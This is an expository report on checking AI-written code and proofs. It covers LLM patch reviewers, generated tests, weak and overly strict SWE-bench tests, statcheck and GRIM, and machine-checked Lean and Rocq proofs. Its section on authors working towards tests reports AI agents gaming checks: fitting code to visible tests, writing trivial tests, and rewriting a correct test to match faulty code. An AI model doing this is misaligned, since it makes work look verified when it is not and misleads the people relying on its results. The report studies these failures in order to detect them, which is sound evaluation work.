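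The main set contains 154 traces from GPT-5.4. Of these, 101 were defective, most often because the patch left out something the task required. A second set contains 59 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44 of them defective. The other 198 traces contain only correct patches or empty submissions, so they show how reviewers treat good work but not how well they find errors in a real patch. The team also built 101 artificial cases, some by deleting one necessary piece from a correct patch.

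Six models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, reviewed the patches. They could accept, reject or answer "uncertain", and a majority of five votes decided. Reading the patch alone worked badly, and Llama accepted all nine patches with missing behaviour. Reading the full trace was little better. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught only 17% of the omissions that way.

The researchers then gave the reviewers an unchecked, structured summary of the changed code, the requirements and possible gaps. The reviewers caught more defective patches but also rejected more acceptable ones. On 32 traces used to design the experiment, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective patches but rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. With the summary, Llama correctly rejected the Django patch because the summary included a warning about 0 and 1. It also rejected about three-quarters of the acceptable patches in the main set.

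Finally, the reviewers saw the results of the official tests. The researchers used the 32 design traces to choose between two ways of presenting these results to each reviewer, then measured performance on the other 122.

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked summary | Over-rejection, unchecked summary | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
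| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and two made no errors. But the official results also determine which verdict counts as correct, so this part of the experiment shows only that most reviewers can use a decisive check when given one. Model size mattered less than the evidence, since Llama with test results did far better than GPT-4.1 without them.

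Qwen-2.5-72B still rejected nearly half of the acceptable patches. In a later analysis of 198 of its wrong rejections, 173 contradicted the evidence they cited. Typically, the model said that the tests had failed while quoting a line that showed a pass. Guo and colleagues recommend that a simple program, rather than a model, act on any test result that is enough to decide the case.

### Reviewing without the official tests

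Nobody has official tests for a new patch, so the team also built a reviewer that has to produce its own evidence. It works through a sequence of checks and stops at the first verdict:

- If the patch is empty, it rejects the patch.
- If static analysis finds an error that the patch caused, it rejects the patch.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and the patch and writes a test, with up to three attempts. If the test fails on the old code for the right reason, its result on the new code decides the verdict.
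- If there is still no verdict, Llama-3.1-8B reviews the evidence and votes five times. It can leave the case undecided.

On 121 GPT-5.4 traces not used in the design, coverage was 0.89 and risk was 0.33. Catch was 0.76, but over-rejection was 0.66. Results on the Gemini traces were similar, with coverage of 0.86, risk of 0.26, catch of 0.80 and over-rejection of 0.67.

These rates imply that about 76% of the rejections on the GPT-5.4 traces were right, but 74% of the patches were defective to begin with, so a rejection was almost no evidence of a defect. The main weakness was the final step, where Llama received 85 of the 121 cases and produced 19 of the 21 wrong rejections. "Measuring a reviewer's errors and reporting what was checked" also discusses reviewers that reject correct code without running it.

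The generated tests did better than Llama, but only at showing that a patch was defective. The patch was defective 82% of the time when a test failed on the patched code, but acceptable only 30% of the time when a test passed.

A correct patch must meet every requirement, so one failure on a valid test is enough to reject a patch. Passing a test leaves the requirements it doesn't cover unchecked. For one Django task, the generated test covered only part of the required behaviour, and the patch passed it but failed the official tests. A failure can also mislead if the test checks for something the task did not require. For another task, even the official fix failed the generated test.

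About 30% of the non-empty patches in this set were acceptable to begin with, so a pass gave a reviewer almost no information. A failure raised the chance of a defect from about 70% to 82%, which is useful but not conclusive. Both figures also rest on at most 22 patches. Guo and colleagues advise against accepting a patch because it passes one generated test, although their experiment used that rule.

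The team reran 18 failed tests in environments that closely matched the original projects, but none produced a new verdict, because the tests themselves were faulty. Adding support for the projects' test systems and a way to repair broken tests raised the number of usable verdicts on the 32 design traces only from 13 to 16.

Letting the reviewer investigate may help more. GPT-4.1 with tools for reading, searching and running code had a risk of 0.36 on a sample of 40 traces, compared with 0.46 for the sequence of checks. But it gave a verdict on only 55% of the traces and read at least 58 times as much text.

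### Writing tests from the specification

A good test depends on knowing what the program should do. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much this knowledge matters. Given a short request, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a small Python function, such as one that keeps a number within a given range. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote the tests for all the functions, including its own. In the main comparison, it saw the request with either an instruction to try invalid inputs and edge cases or a list of rules from the full specification. It wrote the same number of tests in both cases. A hidden set of hand-written tests decided whether each function was correct.

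On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 functions had bugs. The researchers also tried several other ways of writing the tests.

| What the tester worked from | Buggy functions detected |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with a plan of cases to cover | 2 of 30 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| The request, with an instruction to test edge cases | 18 of 30 |
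| The specification as a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The request, with random inputs and general properties to check | 28 of 30 |
| The specification as a list of rules | 30 of 30 |

The content of the specification helped, even when written as an ordinary paragraph. Presenting it as a list of rules helped a little more, probably because the tester wrote one test for each rule and so skipped none. Writing more tests or planning them in advance barely helped.

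Random testing did nearly as well at finding bugs. The tester states properties that should always hold, such as "the result is sorted", and a program checks them on many random inputs. However, 2 of the 15 sets of random tests rejected a correct Roman numeral converter because it accepted "IIII", which the specification allowed.

Freely written tests often included invented requirements in this way. On three other tasks, 33% of the checks in tests written from the request alone raised false alarms on correct code, compared with none for tests written from the rules. One function turned positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names, and all three sets of freely written tests required it to raise an error for zero, although the specification did not. If a model revises its code to pass such tests, it may replace correct behaviour with the tester's guess.

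The comparison is limited because the models that wrote the functions were not given the rules either, so many of their "bugs" were departures from requirements they had no way to infer. The tester without the rules had the same disadvantage. The experiment therefore shows the value of having the requirements more than the value of a particular testing method. As with the empty list, someone has to supply the missing requirement. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part and the description was complete, Haeri and Ghelichi found no bugs in 45 functions, so the rules had nothing to improve.

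Faults in a specification carry over into tests written from it. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests detected only 6 of the 30 buggy functions. When they added a wrong rule, the tests still detected all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests expected a wrong answer.

A correct rule does not guarantee a useful test. One rule required a size of at least 1. The tester tried a size of 0, which the function already rejected, and missed that the function accepted −1. The function had no old version, so the fail-first rule could not have exposed the poor choice of input.

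### Turning review comments into tests

Human reviewers' comments can also be turned into tests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,313 comments on 671 proposed code changes. GPT-5.2 removed questions, praise and other comments that did not identify a specific, verifiable problem, which left 595. For each of these, the model received the code from before and after the code's author addressed the comment. It had up to three attempts to write a test that failed on the earlier version and passed on the later one, and it succeeded for 481 comments. A coding agent then tried to fix each problem using the human comment, without seeing the test. The benchmark consists of the 234 comments for which the agent's fix passed the test.

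In one case, a human reviewer noticed that a function that checks a chat keyboard's layout would crash on the input `[1]`. The resulting test calls the function with `[1]` and expects it to return `False`. OpenAI's Codex raised the same problem in different words. The two comments scored 0 out of 100 on a standard measure of shared phrasing, but the coding agent used Codex's comment to make a change that passed the test.

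The researchers evaluated four review tools in this way. Each tool commented on the proposed changes, the coding agent used the comments to revise the code, and the tests showed whether the original problems were gone. Claude Code's reviews led to a pass on 32.1% of the tests, compared with 24.8% for Devin, 23.1% for PR-Agent and 20.1% for Codex. At least one tool's review led to a pass on 41.5% of the tests. Human reviewers score 100% because the tests are based on their comments, and the coding agent had already fixed every problem using those comments.

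A tool can score low even when most of its comments are right. Two annotators judged 77 of 92 comments from the tools useful, so the tools often raised problems that the human reviewers had not mentioned. The benchmark gives no credit for these comments, and it also does not penalise false ones, which may favour tools that comment more. Claude Code made 1,336 comments and Codex made 324.

Another problem is that only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check its behaviour. The other 192, or 82%, inspect the source text for particular names or patterns. In one example, a human reviewer worried that a database field was too short and asked for Django's `TextField`, which has no fixed limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it. The test looked for `TextField` in the source, so the code revised as Claude Code suggested failed. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence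 that the test distinguishes a full solution from a partial one. But a test that searches for a name would also reject a full solution that used a different name.

On the 42 tests that run code, Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each passed 38.1%. Claude Code's overall lead over the other two came entirely from tests that inspect the source code.

### Testing the tests

A reviewer can check a test by running it on programs for which the right result is already known.

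| Program | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The old code | Fail | The test does not exercise the missing behaviour. |
| A correct fix | Pass | The test is broken or too strict. |
| A correct fix written another way | Pass | The test is tied to one solution. |
| A plausible but wrong fix | Fail | The test is too weak. |

A reviewer of a new patch usually has only the old code. Benchmark maintainers have the original fix and often many attempts by AI agents, so they can run all four comparisons. Most measurements of faulty tests therefore come from benchmarks.

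### Tests that are too weak

The official tests in SWE-bench come from the change that originally solved each problem. Developers wrote them to confirm that one solution, so a wrong solution may also pass. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write more tests to find such cases. They ran each new test on the original fix and on patches from AI agents that had passed the official tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the code to decide whether the official tests had missed an error.

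One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data in two lists, *x* and *y*. The official test had missing values in both lists. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only *x* had a missing value.

The researchers found 36 tasks with inadequate tests in Lite and Verified, two subsets of SWE-bench. On the affected tasks in Lite, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 patches (28.4%) that had previously passed. In Verified, which human developers had already screened, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 (15.7%). These percentages apply only to tasks already identified as having weak tests, so they do not show how often a pass in the whole benchmark is wrong.

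In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively. Their system first finds the lines of code that affect, or depend on, the change and writes tests to run any that existing tests miss. A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault, so a model also writes *mutants*, altered versions of the original fix that contain a subtle error but still pass the official tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each mutant is relevant to the task and whether it behaves differently from the original fix. If a wrong mutant passes all the tests, the system writes another test to reject it.

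The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the official tests for Verified, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Asking a model for more tests was enough to expose wrong patches in 190 tasks. Covering the missed lines raised the count to 198, and using the mutants raised it to 251.

Strengthening tests can also make them too strict. The researchers inspected the results by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the original fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the main figures. Leaving those tasks out instead reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

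Even some of the remaining cases are debatable. One task asked developers to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test used a number instead of text as the password, and 25 patches failed it. The original fix handles numeric passwords, but the request as summarised in *SWE-ABS* does not mention them.

Mutants are especially useful when a change should not alter behaviour. The earlier report on a log-search program claimed that the new version gives the same output as the old one for every valid file. The fail-first rule does not apply because the old code is already correct, but a reviewer can compare both versions on inputs chosen to expose likely mistakes. Because the new version reuses parsed dates, the files should include identical times in different time zones and a date format that changes halfway through. The reviewer can then alter the new version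 to ignore time zones. If the comparison does not detect this error, it would probably miss an accidental one too.

Only a formal proof about the program could cover every valid file, as "Re-deriving proofs and recomputing numbers" explains.

### Tests that are too strict

A wrong patch that passes a test shows that the test is too weak. A test that rejects correct work is harder to identify, because when a patch fails, someone still has to decide whether the patch or the test is at fault.

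Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, use a thought experiment to define when tests are too strict. Several competent developers read the specification but see neither the tests nor the original fix, and each writes a correct solution. The tests are too strict if they would reject any of these solutions. In one Django task, a date-selection form crashed when someone entered a very large year. The specification required only that the crash stop, but the test required the form to return the exact text "0-0-0". A reasonable fix could have returned what the user entered, as the form already did for other invalid dates.

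Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's specification and tests, without seeing the original fix, and scored the gap between the specification and the tests from 1 to 4. A task's tests counted as too strict if both models gave a score of at least 3. The researchers checked this method on 206 tasks that earlier audits and agents' results had sorted. It flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. These were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks may be lower.

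The two models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. On Verified, the 30 best agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. The models might simply have flagged difficult tasks, so this gap alone does not show that the tests are unfair.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that the specification did not support, then reran failed patches. Each loosened set of tests had to reject the unfixed code and accept both the original fix and the agents' patches that had already passed. Of 2,186 failed patches for the flagged tasks, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

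Loosening any test will let more patches through, so for comparison the researchers also took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and required Claude to loosen one requirement in each. This let through 29% of the failed patches, mostly on five tasks. The researchers inspected some of those patches, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When Claude could leave the tests alone and did not see the earlier assessments, it left the tests for all 79 tasks unchanged but loosened those for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks it examined.

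This is good evidence that many of the flagged tests are too strict, but 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct patches. Claude was both one of the original judges and the model that loosened the tests, so the two steps were not independent. Some of its changes also made the tests too lenient. One revised test accepted any full file path containing the program name pylint, including incorrect ones.

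Human audits have also found faulty tests. According to Aggarwal and Hu, OpenAI examined 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That rate applies only to unusually hard tasks, where such faults are likely to be more common.

Counting every newly accepted patch as correct would raise the scores of the best 30 agents on Verified by 33 to 60 tasks out of 500. *SWE-ABS* lowered scores on the same benchmark. Both corrections can be right, because some tasks have weak tests, others have strict ones, and some have both. A patch's official result is therefore a less certain label than many experiments assume, including the groundability study, which used official tests to decide which reviewers were right.

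### Tests that do not depend on the code

Some tests give the same result whether the code is right or wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ReLU, a function that returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If a test uses only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. The paper reports that incomplete testing in KernelBench, a benchmark of agents' ability to write fast programs for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

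Doing nothing can also earn a good score. In τ-bench, an agent helps airline customers, and some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The benchmark counts an empty response to these requests as a success. An agent that did nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without solving any task.

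Before relying on a set of tests, a reviewer can easily check it for these faults. An empty submission and a program that always returns the same value should both fail. A known correct solution should pass, and running it also exposes tests that fail because of missing software or an unavailable website. Repeating the run helps reveal tests whose results change by chance.

In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran the official tests for 523 tasks on both the faulty and the corrected code. They discarded 34 because the results did not follow the expected pattern.

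A sound test can still mislead if a program misreads its result. SWE-bench extracts results from the text that tests print, and its original software sometimes treated a description such as "Tests altering of the primary key" as the name of a test. Yu and colleagues repaired this software while developing UTBoost. The repair alone exposed 64 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had counted as correct.

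### When the author works towards the tests

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the author has worked specifically to pass it, even without intending to cheat. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 of them at the first attempt and cannot solve the rest, but the tests accept one in ten of its wrong patches. With one attempt per task, about 55 patches pass, and 91% of those are correct. If the agent can try each task up to ten times and stop when the tests pass, about 33 wrong patches pass. Only 60% of the passing patches are then correct, although neither the tests nor the agent's ability has changed.

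Agents can also write code just to pass the tests. The usual way to detect this is to show the agent one set of tests and hide another. If it passes the visible tests much more often than the hidden ones, it has probably fitted its code to the visible tests, though a smaller gap can arise because the hidden tests cover more cases. SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, measures this behaviour on long programming tasks. Guo and colleagues cite it as evidence that coding agents already pass visible tests while failing hidden ones.

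The risk is greater when an agent writes both the code and the tests. *SWE-Cycle* compares how six models perform when they only write tests for a finished fix they are given, and when they also set up the software and fix the problem themselves. A separate model that can run code scores the work, and it agreed with human annotators in more than 95% of sampled cases.

All six models wrote worse tests for their own code. Scores for test quality and coverage, judged by reading the tests, fell from 91.0 to 68.6 out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 74.4 to 66.0 for GPT-5.4. Guan and colleagues attribute the decline to agents writing trivial tests to finish quickly. The longer task also leaves more room for other mistakes, so the decline is not a direct measure of gaming.

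The scores for the code show a similar problem. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on the fix alone, its code scored 57.2 when run and 68.0 when read. When it did the whole job, the score from running the code rose to 89.7, but the score from reading it fell to 61.4. For the whole job, the evaluation ran the agent's own tests, after repairing any judged poor. Part of the improvement may be real, since an agent that writes tests can use them to correct its code. But the two scores moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the tests were also easier to pass.

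The fail-first rule offers little protection here. An agent that has seen the fix can write a test that only checks whether a new function exists. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, however badly the function works. Running the test on a wrong version of the function with the same name would expose the problem, because the test would still pass.

A model that can change both code and tests may also rewrite a correct test to match its faulty code. This sometimes happened in a system Haeri and Ghelichi built, in which a model repeatedly revised both, following an earlier method called AlphaCodium. The system produced correct code 72% of the time, the same as a single round of freely written edge-case tests followed by repair.

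The simplest protection is to separate writing the code from writing the tests. Guo and colleagues removed any tests that an agent had added before they ran the official ones. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new tests for review, so the author and tester were different models for the GPT-5.4 patches but not for the Gemini ones. The tester was shown the patch, which could have biased its tests in the patch's favour. The researchers looked for tests that the agent's patch passed but the official fix failed, and found none. Tests written without seeing the patch were worse.

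Hidden tests also lose some of their value with use. An author who learns after each submission whether the patch passed can keep changing it until it passes, even without seeing the tests. A reviewer who expects several rounds of revision should therefore hold back some tests for the final version.

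## Re-deriving proofs and recomputing numbers

A reviewer can check a formula or a proof by working out the result again. Many errors show up before that, in tests that take only a minute.

### Cheap tests first

Suppose a report calculates how long an aircraft takes to fly a distance *d* with the wind behind it and then return against the wind. The aircraft's speed in still air is *v*, the wind speed is *w*, and the report gives the total time as

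*T* = 2*dv* / (*v*² + *w*²).

| Test | What the formula gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A distance divided by a speed, which is a time | Pass |
| No wind | 2*d*/*v*, the correct time in still air | Pass |
| Wind almost as fast as the aircraft | About *d*/*v*, although the return flight should take almost forever | Fail |
| *d* = 300 km, *v* = 200 km/h, *w* = 100 km/h | 2.4 hours, although the two legs take 1 hour and 3 hours | Fail |

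The formula is wrong but passes the first two tests, so a reviewer should try several. Checking units would catch a different error, such as omitting the *v* in the numerator, which would give an answer in hours squared per kilometre.

Limiting cases are most useful when the right answer is obvious. According to the report on the log-search program, the new version parses *k* dates instead of *n* for a file with *n* lines and *k* distinct dates. If every date is different, *k* equals *n* and the new version should save no parsing, which the reviewer can check by running it on such a file.

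Substituting numbers also shows whether two formulas are the same. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. A model answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6*P*/18. Both equal about 0.136*P*, but an automatic grader that compared the written expressions gave the model no credit. The reviewer should avoid special values such as 0 and 1, because different formulas, such as *x* and *x*², can agree there.

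*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and asked for numerical answers to avoid comparing formulas. Two problems still left a convention unspecified, so the team had to accept more than one answer.

A reviewer can test a claim about all whole numbers by searching for a small exception. The expression *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it equals 41 × 41. This one exception disproves the claim that the expression always gives a prime, which the 40 earlier successes could not have proved.

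A wrong argument can also produce a correct number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of derivations in theoretical physics, does not treat numerical agreement as enough to establish that an analytical argument is valid. If the conclusion depends on the argument itself, the reviewer has to redo the derivation.

### Starting from the premises

A reviewer who checks an author's steps can confirm that each follows from the last and still miss an assumption that was wrong from the start. Missing cases are especially easy to overlook because they leave no faulty line to notice. The reviewer should therefore begin a re-derivation by writing down the question, the definitions and the data, and preferably use another method.

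Two errors in TheoPhysEval show the risk of borrowing someone else's steps. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, but two agents used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data specified in the question, a mistake it did not make without web access. Each agent attempted each problem only once per condition, so chance may explain the difference. Access to the literature made little difference to most agents' overall scores. A reviewer can reasonably consult a related paper as long as they check that its assumptions match the problem.

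If the new result differs from the author's, comparing intermediate results helps to locate the error. For the aircraft, the reviewer finds that the outward flight takes *d*/(*v* + *w*) and the return takes *d*/(*v* − *w*). Adding them gives

*T* = 2*dv* / ((*v* + *w*)(*v* − *w*)) = 2*dv* / (*v*² − *w*²).

If the report has the same times for the two legs and the same numerator, the mistake must be in multiplying out the denominator.

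In a longer derivation, the reviewer can start by comparing the two versions at a result near the middle. If they agree there, the reviewer searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Repeating this with 16 shared intermediate results takes about four comparisons. The search can fail if two errors cancel out, and a difference may reflect only a choice of units or notation. The mistake may also be the reviewer's, so both versions of the disputed step need checking.

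Finding the first difference matters because one error can make every later step wrong. In TheoPhysEval, the agent based on GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it into the later ones. A list of wrong final answers would make this look like several separate mistakes. "Reviewing research papers by running code and tracing claims" covers how to choose which of a paper's derivations to check.

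### Statcheck and reported p-values

Readers can check some published numbers without the original data. Psychologists usually report a statistical test with a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which typically depend on the sample size), and a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recompute it.

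The free program statcheck does this automatically. It finds results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recomputes each p-value and flags those that do not match. It also allows for rounding. If a paper reports *t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05, a value of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, which seems to contradict the paper. But the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values between .0498 and .0613, so statcheck does not flag the result.

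Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found 258,105 test results in 16,695 of them. Of those articles with test results, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% contained at least one inconsistency that changed whether the result counted as statistically significant (by convention, p ≤ .05). Among individual results, the rates were 9.7% and 1.4%.

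The more serious errors were more common in results reported as significant (1.56%) than in those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Authors may round p-values down on purpose, or they may check a result less carefully when it is the one they hoped for. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

False alarms arise when an author has a good reason to report a different p-value:

- A *one-tailed test* looks for an effect in only one direction, which can halve the p-value.
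- Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to allow for the extra chances of a false positive.
- Some tests need a correction because the data violate one of their assumptions.

To allow for one-tailed tests, Statcheck searches the article for terms such as "one-tailed". If it finds one, it accepts any result that would be consistent with a one-tailed test, so it can miss a real error elsewhere in the article.

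Statcheck has no such allowance for corrected p-values. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) reports that the program flagged 18 of 86 results in one of his own papers. It marked two as possibly changing significance, including *F*(3, 21) = 3.37. Without a correction, that statistic gives a p-value of about .04, so statcheck would flag a legitimately corrected value above .05 but pass a paper that omits a necessary correction.

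Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. The program read only 67.5% of the results that the human checkers had extracted, mainly because it misses tables and results with extra numbers in the middle. It flagged 56 of the 775 results it read. Eleven of these flags came from corrections for multiple tests and another 11 from p-values reported as .000. The human checkers had accepted those p-values, but statcheck counts them as wrong because a p-value cannot be exactly zero.

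A later study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), found that the program detected 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies and wrongly flagged at most 4% of consistent results, depending on the settings and assumptions. At the worst of both rates, checking 1,000 results, 50 of them inconsistent, would yield about 43 correct flags and 38 false ones. The study also found that corrections were more common than the original audit had estimated, but that they did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies.

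A flag is therefore a reason to read the passage. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* checked every flagged result against the original paper to rule out corrections, one-tailed tests and misread numbers, such as those written with a decimal comma. Even a true inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. If an author types *F*(2, 56) = 1.203 instead of 12.03, the p-value may still be correct.

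### GRIM and impossible means

GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose 25 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible.

The test works best on small samples. With a sample of *N* people and a mean reported to two decimal places, only *N* of the 100 possible endings can occur. A wrong mean with a random ending therefore fails the test with a probability of about 1 − *N*/100, which is 75% for 25 people and 20% for 80. With 100 or more people, every ending is possible, so the test can't detect a wrong mean.

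Brown and Heathers (2017), in *The GRIM Test*, examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71 of them. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean, including 16 that contained several. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine. All nine contained at least one reporting error, and three needed extensive corrections. Authors who share their data may differ from those who do not, so these nine cases do not establish how often the test was right about the other articles it flagged.

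GRIM gives a false alarm when the reviewer uses the wrong sample size or misunderstands the data. If six of the 25 people skipped the question, a total of 66 from the other 19 gives a mean of 3.47. If each person's score is the average of three questions, there are 75 answers, and a total of 260 also gives 3.47. Rounding can also cause a false alarm, because a mean of 3.425 could appear as either 3.42 or 3.43. The test does not apply to weighted averages or to measurements that can take any value, such as reaction times.

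Statcheck and GRIM only test whether numbers are consistent with one another. Invented data will pass both if someone calculates the statistics correctly.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Proofs written for people leave out steps that readers can fill in. A formal proof states every definition and step in a precise language that a program can check. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier results. Lean and Rocq are two widely used systems for writing and checking such proofs.

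When a program checks a proof, the reliability of the proof's author matters much less. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs because the checker rejects any that are invalid. He adds that the checker is a small program, so people can examine it closely.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995, after reviewers found a gap that took a year to repair. The Lean proof follows his argument, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that it fills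 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Nobody has to read those 13 million lines to trust the result, because a bad definition in the middle of the proof would at worst make a later step impossible to prove. The reader needs to check three things:

- whether the final statement, with the definitions it uses, expresses the intended theorem
- whether the proof relies on any extra axioms
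- whether the checker works properly

The first check is unusually easy for Fermat's theorem, which involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, already contained the theorem's statement, and a comparison program confirmed that Claude had proved that same statement. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, told Anthropic that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

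Checkers can also have bugs. Mereja reports that, in the summer of 2026, a bug in Lean's core briefly let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a number sequence. Running a proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

### Whether the formal statement means what was intended

Many statements are harder to read than Fermat's. In September 2026, OpenAI released a formal proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A reader has to examine how the formal version defines a solution, what starting conditions it allows and what counts as breaking down, because the checker does not test whether those definitions match the famous problem.

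Small details can change a statement's meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone might try to express "the two totals are equal" by stating that *a* − *b* is 0, but this also holds whenever *b* is larger. A theorem can also be true but useless because its assumptions contradict each other, so no object satisfies them.

A reviewer can look for these faults by translating the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the original, then comparing the translation with the original. Finding an example that meets all the conditions also helps, as does testing the definitions on familiar cases, including some that should fail.

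How often models write unfaithful statements depends on the standard. In one evaluation, Claude Code wrote formal specifications for programming problems. According to a May 2026 summary on ScienceToStartup, the specifications were "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems, but a stricter method, which requires each specification to be equivalent to a reference version, accepted only 81.3%. The share of unfaithful specifications could thus be around 1% or as high as about 19%. The higher figure may count reasonable readings of an ambiguous problem as unfaithful, and the reference version can itself be wrong. Neither figure necessarily applies to research mathematics, where definitions are often more complicated.

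The comparison is much easier when the original is already formal. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI systems translated all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq into Lean, and the translations were verified. This took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. Such methods can't start from an ordinary sentence, because someone first has to decide what the sentence means.

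### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The difference between what a proved statement says and what people usually take it to mean matters especially for software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes this as work that previously took years of expert effort.

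The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications and wrote proofs that the programs met them for every permitted input. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and a typical one runs to about 600,000 lines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"). Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them line by line.

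The proved property is useful but much narrower than the overall correctness of these libraries. The table uses details from RBC-Ukraine and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

| What a reader might conclude | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| The whole library is safe. | The code that runs from 239 specified entry points |
| The library does its job correctly. | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. |
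| It works on any input. | Inputs smaller than 64 MB |
| It is safe on my computer. | Single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, in a model of Linux |

An image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy such a proof if no assertion checked the orientation. Claude also sometimes fixed a bug and then proved the fixed code safe, so a proof may apply to a newer version than the one a user has installed.

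Still, the proofs cover cases that testing is unlikely to reach. RBC-Ukraine describes an error in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. A fuzzer could run for years without producing such an input.

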